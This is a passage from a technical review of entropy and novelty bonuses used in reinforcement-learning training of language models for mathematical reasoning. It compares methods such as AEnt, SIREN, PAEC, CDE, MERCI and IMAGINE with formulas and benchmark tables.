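In the 99% version, once a single token's probability passes 99%, the set contains only that token, its entropy is zero, and the bonus switches off. The bonus can therefore preserve alternatives, but it can't restore them after training has pushed one token past that threshold. The two-token version keeps pushing entropy up at every position, including those where only one token makes sense. On Countdown, the average probability of the model's most likely token fell to about 0.67 midway through training with the two-token version, while it settled around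 0.9 with the 99% version.

Shen's method, AEnt, excludes far fewer tokens. As Shen defines it, the trainer keeps a fixed share of the vocabulary at each position, the most probable 67% of tokens in one experiment and 75% in another. The 67% setting leaves about 100,000 tokens and lowers the highest possible entropy only from 11.9 to 11.5 nats. Even so, AEnt improved on GRPO by an average of 1.8 points over six tests, compared with 0.3 for a plain entropy bonus. If excluding nonsense tokens is what matters, this gain is hard to explain, unless it came from AEnt's other component, an adjustable coefficient. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because Shen evaluated each method at the point in training where its average test score was highest.

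SIREN, from Jiang and colleagues, applies an entropy bonus only at selected positions in an answer. It discards improbable tokens, ranks the positions by the entropy that remains, and gives the bonus to the highest-ranked ones. These positions tend to hold words that direct the argument, such as "Once" and "Then". Qwen2.5-Math-7B's mean accuracy rose from 44.2% to 46.1%. Its majority-vote accuracy, which counts a problem as solved if the model's most common answer is correct, rose from 48.7% to 54.6%.

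Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAEC*, replace the hard cutoff with a continuous weight. A position scores higher if its entropy is close to the maximum for the plausible tokens there, and also if its two most likely tokens have similar probabilities. The second part of the score is $2/(1 + p_1/p_2)$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of those two tokens. A tie scores 1, and 0.9 against 0.05 scores 0.11. Words such as "Therefore", "Since" and "Let" received high weights.

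On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, PAEC raised majority-vote accuracy from 35.5% to 41.6% and mean accuracy from 30.3% to 32.7%. Majority-vote accuracy fell to 38.0% without the comparison of the two leading tokens, and to 36.6% with a looser threshold for choosing positions. The group points out that uncertainty is only a stand-in for importance, because nobody has checked whether changing the token at a highly weighted position would change the rest of the solution.

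### Letting the coefficient follow the entropy

A fixed coefficient can suit one stage of training and fail at another. In a GRPO run by Shen with a constant coefficient, entropy was stable early on, then began to swing sharply after step 200, while accuracy levelled off. AEnt therefore adjusts the coefficient after every step. The trainer sets a lower and an upper limit for entropy, $\mathcal{H}_{low}$ and $\mathcal{H}_{high}$, and a step size $\beta$:

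$$c_H \leftarrow \begin{cases} c_H + \beta\,(\mathcal{H}_{low} - \mathcal{H}) & \text{if } \mathcal{H} < \mathcal{H}_{low} \\ c_H - \beta\,(\mathcal{H} - \mathcal{H}_{high}) & \text{if } \mathcal{H} > \mathcal{H}_{high} \end{cases}$$

The coefficient stays the same while entropy is between its limits, and the coefficient has its own upper and lower limits. In one of Shen's runs, the entropy limits were 0.15 and 0.24, and the starting coefficient and the step size were both 0.002. From that start, one adjustment would raise the coefficient to 0.0022 if entropy fell to 0.05, or lower it to 0.0016 if entropy rose to 0.44.

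In a direct test, the adjustable and constant coefficients led to similar accuracy. With the constant coefficient, however, entropy rose sharply in the middle of training, and the model wrote longer answers with repeated reasoning, which did not raise its scores. AEnt reached GRPO's best score in 35 hours of GPU time, while GRPO took 57. AEnt took 69 hours to reach its own best score, which was higher.

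The adjustable rule still needs tuning. Shen used entropy limits of 0.15 and 0.24 for one model and 0.35 and 0.62 for another, so a trainer has to know roughly what entropy range suits each model. SIREN and PAEC avoid this by measuring entropy at the start of training. SIREN penalises the squared difference from that starting value, whether entropy rises or falls. PAEC sets a floor at a fraction of the starting value and adds a penalty only when entropy drops below it, so the model can become somewhat more certain without penalty. Both measure the target or floor at the selected positions, so the model can still become more certain in the rest of an answer.

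### Limiting the updates that remove variety

The remaining token-level remedies leave entropy out of the objective and weaken the updates that reduce it. The simplest is Clip-Higher, from the training system DAPO. The usual clipping limit of 20% only affects tokens with a probability below about 0.83, because a 20% increase would take any higher probability past 1. A token at 0.05, for example, gets credit only up to 0.06. Clip-Higher raises the upper limit to 28%, so the same token gets credit up to 0.064, and keeps the lower limit at 20%. CISPO, from the Chinese developer MiniMax, also changes clipping, so that important tokens keep their influence on the update.

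Cui and colleagues restrict high-covariance tokens in two ways. Clip-Cov leaves these tokens out of the update, while KL-Cov keeps them in but penalises changes in their probabilities. The share of tokens to restrict is a matter of judgement. Hu and colleagues applied KL-Cov to 0.2% of tokens, following the original code, while Huang and colleagues applied it to 20%.

Another approach, the forking-tokens method, updates the model only at the 20% of positions with the highest entropy. The idea is that most tokens just fill out sentences, and training on them lowers the model's entropy without improving its reasoning. With this method, Jiang and colleagues measured a mean accuracy 0.9 points below their baseline, and Huang and colleagues found small gains on some tasks and losses on others.

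### Adding entropy to the advantage

*Reasoning with Exploration* puts entropy into the advantage instead of the objective. Each token's advantage $A$ becomes

$$A + \min\!\left(\frac{\alpha\,\mathcal{H}}{\kappa},\; \frac{|A|}{\kappa}\right)$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy at that token's position, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the addition, and $\kappa$ caps it. With the paper's settings for GRPO, $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\kappa = 2$, a token with an advantage of +1 at the example position gets +1.08, and one with an advantage of −1 gets −0.92. The cap means that the addition can never turn a negative advantage into a positive one. The optimiser treats the entropy value as a fixed number, so nothing in the update directly rewards the model for becoming less certain.

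The objection is that this speeds up the collapse where it matters most. A token in a correct answer now gets a stronger push if the model was unsure at that point, which makes the model surer there. The paper presents this as an advantage because the addition shrinks as the model gains confidence, so the method cannot over-reward exploration for long. The researchers wanted the model to check its work and connect its steps more reliably within an answer, rather than to vary more between answers, so training should make words such as "however" and "verify" habitual. They report gains in single-attempt accuracy and in pass@k, with $k$ as high as 256 on the hardest tests.

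The mathematics is less favourable than either side of this dispute suggests, because the addition has no average effect on the likely token's logit as long as the cap does not apply. The addition at a position is then the same amount, $b$, whichever token the model draws. If the model draws the likely token, which happens nine times in ten at the example position, the addition raises that token's logit in proportion to $0.1b$. If it draws one of the others, which happens one time in ten, the addition lowers the likely token's logit in proportion to $0.9b$.

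The remaining effect depends on chance and on clipping. Long answers rarely pass through the same position twice, so a batch usually contains one draw from each position, most often the likely token. When the model draws a rare token, the upper clipping limit can restrict how much its probability rises, while a token already at probability 0.9 never reaches that limit. Both effects tend to sharpen the distribution. In Jiang and colleagues' own test of the method, mean accuracy was 43.5%, compared with 44.2% for their baseline. The original experiments used a different baseline that already included Clip-Higher, so the two results do not necessarily contradict each other.

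### Moving variety from tokens to whole answers

All these methods try to keep single tokens uncertain. Hu and colleagues argue that long reasoning needs varied solutions, each of which the model writes with confidence. Their method, Info-GRPO, splits each group of 16 rollouts in two. Eight come from the ordinary prompt. For the other eight, the trainer adds a line announcing a random seed, a number from 1 to 10 that has no bearing on the problem. The training objective becomes

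$$J_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda\,\big(\alpha\,\mathcal{H}_{\text{plain}} - \mathcal{H}_{\text{seeded}}\big)$$

with $\lambda = 0.005$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. It rewards entropy in answers to the plain prompt and penalises it, twice as strongly, in answers to the seeded one. After training, users send ordinary prompts without seeds.

The design uses the earlier decomposition of strategy entropy, with the seed in place of the question. It aims for high mutual information between seed and strategy, which is the overall entropy of the strategies minus the entropy that remains once the seed is known. A model with an algebraic and a geometric method would reach the maximum if, for example, odd seeds always led to algebra and even seeds to geometry.

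The objective the group actually uses differs from this because it measures the first entropy on plain prompts instead of on the mixture of all seeded ones. A model that chose randomly between the two methods on plain prompts, but used algebra for every seed, would score as high as one that linked each seed to a method. The objective therefore does not require different seeds to produce different answers. In practice, the researchers compared the meaning of answers and found more variety between seeds than within one. They acknowledge that they have not shown how much of the gain comes from the seeds, since they did not run a version with one fixed seed.

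Both added terms matter. Adding seeds to GRPO without the entropy terms lowered average accuracy on Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 45.04% to 42.23%. Setting $\alpha$ to 1, which brings the objective closest to true mutual information, destabilised training on the R1-derived Qwen model. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME was 52.5%, compared with 62.1% at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 57.9% for GRPO. Entropy fell faster during training under Info-GRPO than under GRPO, which could be mistaken for collapse if viewed alone, but reward also rose faster.

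The group retrained GRPO and several rival methods from the same starting models. The table gives mean@8 averaged over five mathematics tests.

| Starting model | Before training | GRPO | DAPO | Skywork-OR1's method | Info-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.58 | 41.22 | 38.72 | 40.43 | 41.42 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.48 | 45.04 | 46.79 | 47.95 | 49.05 |
| R1-derived Qwen, 7B | 60.46 | 62.45 | 63.30 | 63.48 | 65.99 |
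| R1-derived Llama, 8B | 57.17 | 58.73 | 59.55 | not run | 61.62 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, Info-GRPO scored 0.2 points above GRPO, effectively a tie. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which were tested only on this model, scored 39.34 and 39.32, both below GRPO. The comparison is not quite like for like, because these two kept their original settings of eight rollouts per prompt instead of 16 and half the learning rate. Smaller groups of rollouts also more often produce no update.

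Typical attempts on this model were no better with Info-GRPO than with GRPO, but Info-GRPO's answers were more varied and covered more problems, with a pass@8 of 55.67% against 52.68%. The extra variety did not always help. On the 2025 AIME, Info-GRPO had the most diverse answers of all the methods but a mean accuracy of 8.75%, compared with 10.83% for GRPO. The researchers conclude that variety helps only if the model can already produce sound solutions.

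The gains on the other three models are larger, from 2.9 to 4.0 points, but small tests account for much of them, because the average gives each test equal weight. On the R1-derived Qwen model, the 30-problem 2025 AIME contributes about two thirds of the average gain. On the two largest tests, with 500 and 272 problems, Info-GRPO was 0.35 and 0.78 points ahead. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it was slightly behind GRPO on the 500-problem test. The Llama model is the exception, with a gain of 5.2 points on that test, although DAPO gained nearly as much. On a coding test of 279 problems, mean@8 rose from 38.1% to 40.1%. The group trained each model once per method, so it could not measure how much scores vary between runs.

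### Comparing the remedies

Five of the papers include results for rival methods or for a plain bonus, so they show how a method performs when people other than its inventors test it. The table gives the change in mean accuracy, in percentage points, from each group's own baseline. Huang and colleagues used PPO as their baseline, and every other group used a form of GRPO. The columns cover, in order, the starting models Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (on MATH alone), and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B again.

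| Remedy | Jiang and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Hu and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Shen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bonus | +0.3 | +0.8 | – | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Bonus on plausible tokens or chosen positions | SIREN +1.9 | PAEC +2.4 | – | TRE +0.8 | AEnt +1.8 |
| Coefficient that follows entropy | – | AER +2.1 | Skywork-OR1 −0.8 | – | part of AEnt |
| Changed clipping | – | CISPO +2.0 | DAPO −2.5 | – | – |
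| Clip-Cov | −1.2 | +1.3 | −1.9 | – | – |
| KL-Cov | +0.3 | +1.3 | −1.9 | +0.3 | – |
| Updates only at uncertain positions | −0.9 | – | – | +0.1 | – |
| Entropy added to the advantage | −0.7 | – | – | – | – |
| Random seeds | – | – | Info-GRPO +0.2 | – | – |

AER (adaptive entropy regularization) adjusts the entropy coefficient based on problem difficulty and a target that depends on the starting entropy. DAPO combines Clip-Higher with three other changes, including a penalty for overlong answers, so its row does not show the effect of clipping alone.

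In every column the best result belongs to the group's own method. The other methods' results scatter around zero, and those for Clip-Cov and KL-Cov change sign from one group to another. Researchers have more chance to tune their own method than someone else's, and the hundredfold difference in the share of tokens KL-Cov treats suggests that settings can matter as much as the choice of method. On the smaller model, Huang and colleagues found that their 20% version of KL-Cov gained 1.19 points on MATH, almost as much as TRE's 1.24.

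The plain bonus is the only remedy that has given consistent results across four groups, and the gain was less than one point. Restricting the bonus to plausible tokens looks more promising, since four groups found gains with four different versions, but no group in the table tested a version it hadn't invented. For a trainer who has confirmed a collapse, a restricted bonus with an entropy floor is a reasonable first choice, mainly because it is less likely than a plain bonus to ruin a long run.

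### What developers have put in their training recipes

Companies that release their models openly mostly leave the entropy bonus out of their published recipes. Shen notes that DeepSeek's GRPO and the ByteDance-led DAPO do not use entropy regularisation, which is common in games and robotics. DAPO relies on its higher clipping limit instead, and MiniMax took a similar approach with CISPO in its 2025 report on the M1 model.

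The Chinese developer Skywork included an entropy bonus when training Skywork-OR1, a family of open reasoning models. Yang and colleagues compare this to AER because both methods change the strength of the bonus during training. According to Hu and colleagues, Skywork did this to reduce premature convergence and improve test results. When Hu and colleagues tested the method with a target entropy of 0.2, it beat GRPO by 2.9 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and by 1.0 on the R1-derived Qwen model, but scored 0.8 points lower on Qwen2.5-7B.

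## Rewarding answers the model finds surprising or has rarely produced

A novelty bonus rewards a model for particular answers, whereas an entropy bonus rewards it for keeping its next token uncertain, regardless of what it writes. Researchers have based novelty bonuses on how improbable an answer is under the model's own probabilities and on how often the model has already produced similar answers.

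### The perplexity bonus

Curiosity-Driven Exploration (CDE), the method that Dai and colleagues developed mainly at the Chinese company Tencent, measures improbability. For an answer $o$ with $T$ tokens to a prompt $q$, the bonus is

$$B(q,o) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln \pi(o_t \mid o_{<t}, q)$$

This is the average surprisal of the answer's tokens. Strictly speaking, perplexity is the exponential of this average, but CDE uses the average itself.

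At the example position with probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, entropy is 0.39 nats whichever token the model draws, while surprisal is 0.11 for the likely token and 3.0 for either unlikely one. If every position in a ten-token answer had these probabilities, the entropy bonus would be 0.39 for any answer. The perplexity bonus would be 0.11 for an answer with only likely tokens, 0.39 with one unlikely token, and 0.68 with two.

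Because the bonus is averaged over the answer's length, padding an answer with predictable text lowers it. But if a model opens a 1,000-token proof with one unusual step and then follows it through confidently, that step adds only about 0.003 nats to the average. Writing familiar steps in odd words throughout would raise the average far more. Dai and colleagues also saw that the model might collect the bonus with improbable but poor answers, so they capped it at a fraction of the correctness reward and removed it partway through training.

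### What the bonus does to confidence

Dai and colleagues prove a theorem about how the perplexity bonus changes the model's confidence. Among correct answers, the more surprising ones gain relatively more probability. Among incorrect answers, the less surprising ones lose relatively more. The proof assumes rewards of +1 for correct answers and −1 for incorrect ones, and a cap small enough that the bonus never changes the sign of a reward. It also assumes a single idealised update, which finds the best new policy for the given rewards, minus a KL penalty for moving away from the old policy. That update has an exact solution:

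$$\pi_{t+1}(o \mid q) = \frac{\pi_t(o \mid q)\, \exp\!\big(\eta\,[\,r(q,o) + b(q,o)\,]\big)}{Z(q)}$$

Here $r$ is the correctness reward, $b$ the capped bonus, $\eta$ the step size, and $Z(q)$ the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. If two answers to the same prompt are both correct or both incorrect, $r$ and $Z$ cancel, and the ratio of their probabilities changes by a factor of $e^{\eta(b_1 - b_2)}$. With $\eta = 1$ and bonuses of 0.3 and 0.1, the ratio shifts by a factor of 1.22 in favour of the more surprising answer.

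The bonus is calculated the same way for correct and incorrect answers. Dai and colleagues describe its effect on incorrect answers as a penalty for confident mistakes, which also means that unusual mistakes are penalized less. Two answers that both reach the cap receive the same bonus, however much they differ in surprisal.

GRPO compares each rollout with the others in its group, so it does not perform the idealised update. If all four rollouts in a group are wrong and one earns a larger bonus than the other three, that rollout can get an advantage of +1.73, the same as a lone correct answer would. The cap keeps a wrong answer's reward negative, but its advantage can still be positive.

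### Disagreement among value heads

CDE's other bonus is for PPO. Dai and colleagues give PPO's critic several output layers, called heads, on top of one shared network. Each head predicts the reward and trains on its own random fraction $\zeta$ of the data. The bonus at each token is the standard deviation of the heads' predictions. For an unfamiliar partial solution, four heads might predict success chances of 20%, 30%, 60% and 70%, for a bonus of 0.21. After training on many similar solutions, they might predict 44%, 45%, 45% and 46%, and the bonus would fall to 0.007.

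Disagreement between the heads should resist noise better than surprisal does. If a certain kind of solution succeeds half the time at random, its outcome never becomes predictable, but every head can learn that the chance is 50%. The disagreement then disappears, so the model would stop being rewarded for repeating that kind of solution. A surprisal reward can instead keep an agent watching a television that shows random noise.

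A second theorem connects this disagreement to counting. It applies to a linear Markov decision process, a simplified setting in which rewards and transitions are linear functions of a known list of features $\phi$ that describes each situation and action. In that setting, the standard deviation across heads approaches a multiple of

$$\sqrt{\phi^\top \Lambda^{-1} \phi}, \qquad \Lambda = \lambda I + \sum_i \phi_i \phi_i^\top$$

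where the sum runs over past experience and $\lambda$ is a small constant. If every situation has a feature of its own, $\Lambda$ is simply a table of visit counts, and the expression becomes $1/\sqrt{n+\lambda}$, which is nearly the $1/\sqrt{n}$ bonus from work on games.

The theorem also assumes that the noise in the rewards has the same distribution everywhere. This fails for right-or-wrong rewards, whose variance is 0.25 on a problem the model solves half the time and about 0.01 on one it solves 99% of the time. The multiple in the theorem equals $\sigma\sqrt{(1-\zeta)/\zeta}$, where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, so it is $\sigma$ at $\zeta = 0.5$ but zero at $\zeta = 1$, when every head trains on all the data. Dai and colleagues used $\zeta = 1$ in their main runs with two and four heads, so the theorem does not explain why the heads disagreed in those runs. The disagreement probably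 came from the heads' different random starting weights.

The measurements fit the counting interpretation better than the proof does. Average disagreement fell steadily during training, and it was lower on the training problems than on two sets the critic had not trained on, one of competition mathematics and one of graduate-level science.

### Accuracy on Qwen3-4B

Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, for 300 steps on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The table gives the accuracy of single attempts, based on one answer per problem on MATH and averaged over 16 answers on the other tests.

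| Training | MATH | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1 | 10.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| GRPO | 87.3 | 63.6 | 20.8 | 21.0 | 48.2 |
| GRPO, perplexity bonus | 87.7 | 67.8 | 23.3 | 23.5 | 50.6 |
| PPO | 86.6 | 64.1 | 17.8 | 17.5 | 46.5 |
| PPO, perplexity bonus | 87.9 | 66.1 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 47.7 |
| PPO, 4 heads | 87.3 | 63.9 | 21.5 | 21.5 | 48.5 |
| PPO, 16 heads | 88.3 | 65.0 | 20.5 | 20.0 | 48.6 |

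The perplexity bonus raised GRPO's average accuracy by 2.4 points, with gains on every test. Accuracy rose 2.5 points on each AIME, or about 12 more correct answers out of 480. Pass@16 on the 2024 AIME rose from 41.9% to 48.5%, which is about two more problems out of 30. The effect on pass@16 is unclear for AMC 2023, another competition test. The paper's main results show a rise from 89.1% to 89.5% with the bonus, but a second table shows a fall from 91.1% to 89.2%. The gain in average accuracy depended on reducing the bonus during training, since a run with a constant bonus averaged 48.2%, the same as plain GRPO.

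Two heads added almost nothing to PPO (46.6%), and eight (48.1%) did slightly worse than four. The best PPO run was only 0.4 points ahead of GRPO without any bonus. GRPO needs no critic, so a trainer who already uses it has little reason to switch to PPO for the multi-head bonus. The theorem requires each head to receive a random share of the data, but the size of that share hardly affected the results. Four heads averaged 48.4% at $\zeta = 0.5$ and 48.5% at $\zeta = 1$.

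### Calibration collapse

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its chance of being right. Early in the plain GRPO run, correct answers had lower average surprisal than incorrect ones, so the model was more confident when it was right. This gap shrank during training and eventually vanished, which Dai and colleagues named calibration collapse. With the perplexity bonus, the gap lasted throughout training.

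Confidence needs to track correctness in use as well as in training, because some systems generate several answers and keep the one in which the model is most confident. Dai and colleagues suspect that confidence can be unreliable because training rewards only the final answer and neglects the reasoning before it.

They attribute the bonus's effect to the suppression of confident errors. The theorem, however, predicts the same shift toward surprising answers among correct and incorrect answers, so on its own it doesn't predict a lasting gap in surprisal between them. A simpler explanation is that the bonus slowed the fall in entropy, which the group also observed. If every answer's surprisal falls toward zero, the gap must shrink too, even if wrong answers remain relatively more surprising. For example, if surprisals of 0.4 and 0.6 both fall tenfold, the difference between them falls from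 0.2 to 0.02. Ranking answers by confidence would work equally well before and after that fall. A more useful measure than the gap would be how often a correct answer has lower surprisal than an incorrect answer to the same question.

Surprisal also measures confidence in wording, and a model can be sure of a result but undecided about how to explain it. The evidence comes from the training rollouts of one 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Whether assistants in use lose their calibration for the same reason is untested.

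### Surprise when there is no answer key

CoVo uses a surprisal bonus for a different purpose. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained models on questions without using the correct answers. The model writes several solutions to each question, and the trainer collects the different final answers. At each step of a solution, the trainer checks which of those answers the model finds most probable. In correct solutions, the most probable answer tends to match the solution's own final answer from an early step, while in incorrect ones it keeps changing for longer. CoVo's main reward is therefore higher when a solution's own answer is the most probable at most steps and the changes stop early.

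The method needs answers to compare, and if all the solutions agree, there is nothing to learn from. The researchers added a curiosity term to keep the solutions varied:

$$r_{\text{cur}} = \text{average surprisal of the step's tokens} \;-\; \ln\!\big(\mathrm{KL}(P,\mathcal{U}) + 1\big)$$

In the second part, $P$ is the token probability distribution of the step and $\mathcal{U}$ is a uniform distribution. The penalty grows as the probabilities become more uneven, which stops a few extremely improbable tokens from accounting for most of the bonus.

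The two parts of this reward partly conflict, because the main reward favours solutions that the model finds consistent and the curiosity term favours text that it finds unlikely. Trained on the combined reward, Llama3.2-3B-Instruct still reached 51.2% on 500 problems from MATH, close to the 51.8% it reached after GRPO with an answer key. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 68.2%, more than it did after GRPO. These scores do not measure what the curiosity term contributed on its own.

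### Why hashing whole answers failed

Dai and colleagues tried counting before settling on surprisal, which depends only on the model's current probabilities. A count depends on what the model has produced before, so it can distinguish an answer the model has produced a thousand times from one it is producing for the first time.

Exact counts are useless for long texts because almost none occurs twice, so they used SimHash, which groups similar texts. They summarised each prompt and answer as one embedding, a list of numbers from the model's last layer. They multiplied the embedding by a random matrix and kept only the sign of each result, giving a short code of plus and minus signs. Answers with the same code share a bucket, and each answer in a bucket of $n$ answers gets a bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

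Most answers landed in the same bucket or in neighbouring ones. The random matrix gives two embeddings a different sign at each position with a probability equal to the angle between them divided by 180 degrees, so embeddings 10 degrees apart have a 40% chance of sharing all 16 signs of a 16-sign code. Two solutions to the same equation, one by substitution and one by factoring, share a prompt, a subject and much of their vocabulary, so their embeddings may well be that close. Dai and colleagues concluded that one embedding can't capture the differences between long chains of reasoning. When nearly all answers have the same count, they get the same bonus, which GRPO cancels by comparing answers within the group.

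### Counting with coin flips

*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces MERCI, which estimates a count for every token position instead of one for the whole answer. MERCI uses a coin-flipping network, a method from earlier research on exploration in reinforcement learning.

Each time the model reaches a state, meaning the text up to a certain token, the trainer flips a set of fair coins and records each as +1 or −1. A small network learns to predict the flips from the state. Prediction is impossible, since the flips are random, and the network does best by giving the average of all the flips recorded for that state. That average contains the count. After one visit, the average of one coin is +1 or −1, and its square is 1. After two visits, the average is +1, 0, 0 or −1 with equal chances, so its square is 1 half the time and 0 half the time, which gives 1/2 on average. In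 general, the expected square is $1/n$ after $n$ visits. With $d$ coins per visit and a network output $f(s)$, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{d}\,\lVert f(s) \rVert^2 \approx \frac{1}{n(s)}$$

A single coin would give a poor estimate, because two flips often cancel and make a state visited twice look infinitely familiar. MERCI uses 20 coins, but even with a perfect network, its estimate for a frequently visited state is typically off by about 30%.

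The text up to a given token rarely occurs twice either, so the estimate depends on similarity between states. The network takes as input a state's representation from the last layer of a second copy of the language model, and states with similar representations get similar estimates. Dai and colleagues also relied on similarity, but MERCI compares positions within an answer, so it can detect an unusual step surrounded by familiar text. The second copy requires a lot of memory, although the network itself is small.

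Zhang and colleagues found that the passages with the highest estimates included unusual lines of reasoning, specialised mathematical terms, and Python code with invented output, although the model could not run code. They therefore filter out code and other irrelevant text before computing the bonus.

### Why variances come before the square root

The trainer has to turn thousands of estimates into one bonus for the answer. MERCI does this with the uncertainty Bellman equation, which tracks how unsure a learner should be about the total reward it will receive from some point onward. Normally there are two sources of doubt: the rewards themselves, and where each action will lead. A language model solving a mathematics problem has only the first, because adding a token has an entirely predictable result. In simplified notation, the uncertainty $U_h$ at step $h$ then satisfies

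$$U_h \le \mathrm{Var}(\hat{r}_h) + \mathbb{E}[\,U_{h+1}\,]$$

where $\hat{r}_h$ is the estimated reward at that step. The variance of an estimate shrinks in proportion to the number of observations, so MERCI uses $1/n$ for each step's variance.

The equation adds variances, but the bonus should be a standard deviation, so the square root has to come after the sum. If an answer has $H$ steps with a variance of 1 each, the total variance is $H$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{H}$. Taking the square root at every step and then adding would give $H$. The two results are 10 and 100 for an answer of 100 tokens, and 20 and 400 for an answer of 400 tokens. An answer four times as long should earn twice the bonus, but adding standard deviations quadruples it, which encourages the model to ramble.

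The rule depends on the proof's assumption that errors at different steps are independent. But neighbouring positions in one answer share nearly all of their text, so their counts tend to rise and fall together. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the correct total would be $H$. In mathematics, the only reward comes at the end, and the uncertainty that MERCI assigns to each token is a proxy for novelty.

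MERCI's working formula also divides by the answer's length $l$:

$$\mathcal{B} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{l}\sum_{i} \frac{1}{d}\,\lVert f(s_i) \rVert^2}$$

The sum covers only the tokens kept after filtering. If all of them are kept and each has a variance of 1, the bonus is 1 at any length, so it no longer grows with $\sqrt{H}$. The part of the theory that remains is that concentrated novelty gets a larger bonus than it would if standard deviations were averaged. Four tokens with variances of 1, 0, 0 and 0 get a bonus of 0.5, the same as four tokens with variances of 0.25 each, while averaging standard deviations would give 0.25 and 0.5. Mean accuracy over six mathematics tests was slightly higher when variances were added first (42.2%) than when standard deviations were added instead (41.9%).

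Zhang and colleagues compare the bonuses within each group of rollouts and add only the above-average ones to the advantages, with a cap proportional to the size of the ordinary advantage. When the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong, the ordinary advantage is zero, so the cap is zero too. MERCI therefore has no direct effect on problems that the model always fails, where GRPO most needs improvement.

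### MERCI on mathematics and database queries

For mathematics, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and with DAPO, each with and without the bonus. The table gives pass@k in percent for each test, followed by the averages.

| Test | $k$ | Before training | GRPO | GRPO + MERCI | DAPO | DAPO + MERCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 256 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 56.7 | 60.0 |
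| AIME 2024 | 256 | 70.0 | 76.7 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| Minerva | 16 | 50.4 | 64.0 | 63.2 | 66.9 | 66.5 |
| MATH (500 problems) | 16 | 88.6 | 91.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 91.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 16 | 56.7 | 59.7 | 60.9 | 60.9 | 62.1 |
| College Math | 8 | 44.2 | 49.2 | 48.9 | 48.3 | 50.2 |
| Average pass@k | | 60.5 | 65.2 | 67.4 | 66.9 | 69.0 |
| Average mean@k | | 20.3 | 40.5 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 44.9 |

The paper prints an average pass@k of 65.8 for GRPO, but its six scores average 65.2.

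Mean accuracy improved on all six tests under both algorithms, by 0.9 to 3.8 points. Pass@k, which should respond most to extra exploration, improved less consistently. It fell slightly in five of the twelve comparisons (Minerva and MATH under both algorithms, and College Math under GRPO). Under GRPO, the whole average gain in pass@k comes from the two AIME tests, where MERCI solved four more problems out of 60.

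After 120 steps of GRPO, the model solved 15 of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME at least once in 256 attempts, down from 16 before training (a drop in pass@256 from 53.3% to 50.0%). With the bonus, it solved 18. GRPO raised the average success rate on the same test from 4.4% to 11.2%. GRPO's one-problem drop is too small to prove a loss, but the decline continued with longer training. After 260 steps, the GRPO model solved 14 problems, and its average pass@k over all six tests fell to 61.6%. Zhang and colleagues had stopped their main GRPO runs at 120 steps because pass@k dropped sharply after that. They compared the longer GRPO run with the 120-step MERCI run, so their results do not show whether the bonus would have prevented the later decline.

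They also tested MERCI on writing SQL, the standard language for database queries. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a collection of questions called Bird, then tested it on Bird and a second collection, Spider. For the single-answer scores, the model always chose the most probable token.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | GRPO + MERCI | DAPO | DAPO + MERCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird, single answer | 42.4 | 60.7 | 63.0 | 63.2 | 64.1 |
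| Bird, pass@16 | 75.1 | 74.6 | 74.9 | 75.9 | 76.1 |
| Spider, single answer | 69.0 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 76.8 | 77.3 |
| Spider, pass@16 | 94.6 | 82.9 | 85.6 | 87.2 | 88.5 |

On Spider, the untrained model has a higher pass@16 than any trained model. Training improved single answers but removed many of the rarer successes. GRPO lowered pass@16 by 11.7 points without the MERCI bonus and by 9.0 with it, so the bonus prevented about a quarter of the loss. Under DAPO, it prevented about a sixth. On Bird, pass@8 under DAPO was slightly lower with the bonus (73.6%) than without it (73.9%).

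### Random network distillation for wrong answers

*Navigate the Unknown* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) adapts random network distillation to reasoning, in a method first called i-MENTOR and later renamed IMAGINE. As in the version for games, the bonus is the error of a network that learns to copy a frozen one, so an answer unlike the earlier ones should get a larger bonus.

A direct translation would compute the error at every token, but the researchers found that this badly damaged performance. They illustrate the problem with five answers to one question, of 253, 416, 515, 549 and 701 tokens, which together give the copying network 2,434 partial answers to learn from. All five supply partial answers of up to 253 tokens, but only one supplies any longer than 549. Because the network trains on far fewer long texts, these stay unfamiliar and keep earning a bonus, so the model learns to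 write longer answers. IMAGINE feeds each complete answer to the network once, which removes the imbalance and most of the computation.

The researchers give the bonus only to wrong answers, to concentrate exploration on problems the model has not yet solved. They add it after GRPO has computed the advantages, because including it in the reward could give correct answers negative advantages. Suppose a group has two correct answers with a reward of 1 and two wrong ones with a bonus of 1.2. If the bonus were part of the reward, the mean would be 1.1, and the correct answers would get advantages of −1 and the wrong ones +1. Adding it afterwards leaves the correct answers at +1, though the wrong ones still get +0.2 because the formula doesn't cap the bonus. In an all-wrong group, every answer gets a positive update, and the least familiar gets the strongest.

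The networks are tiny, with their own 16-number representation of the text and three layers, the last of which outputs a single number. The method therefore needs little compute, but such networks can hardly represent the steps of a solution and may react mainly to unusual words and numbers.

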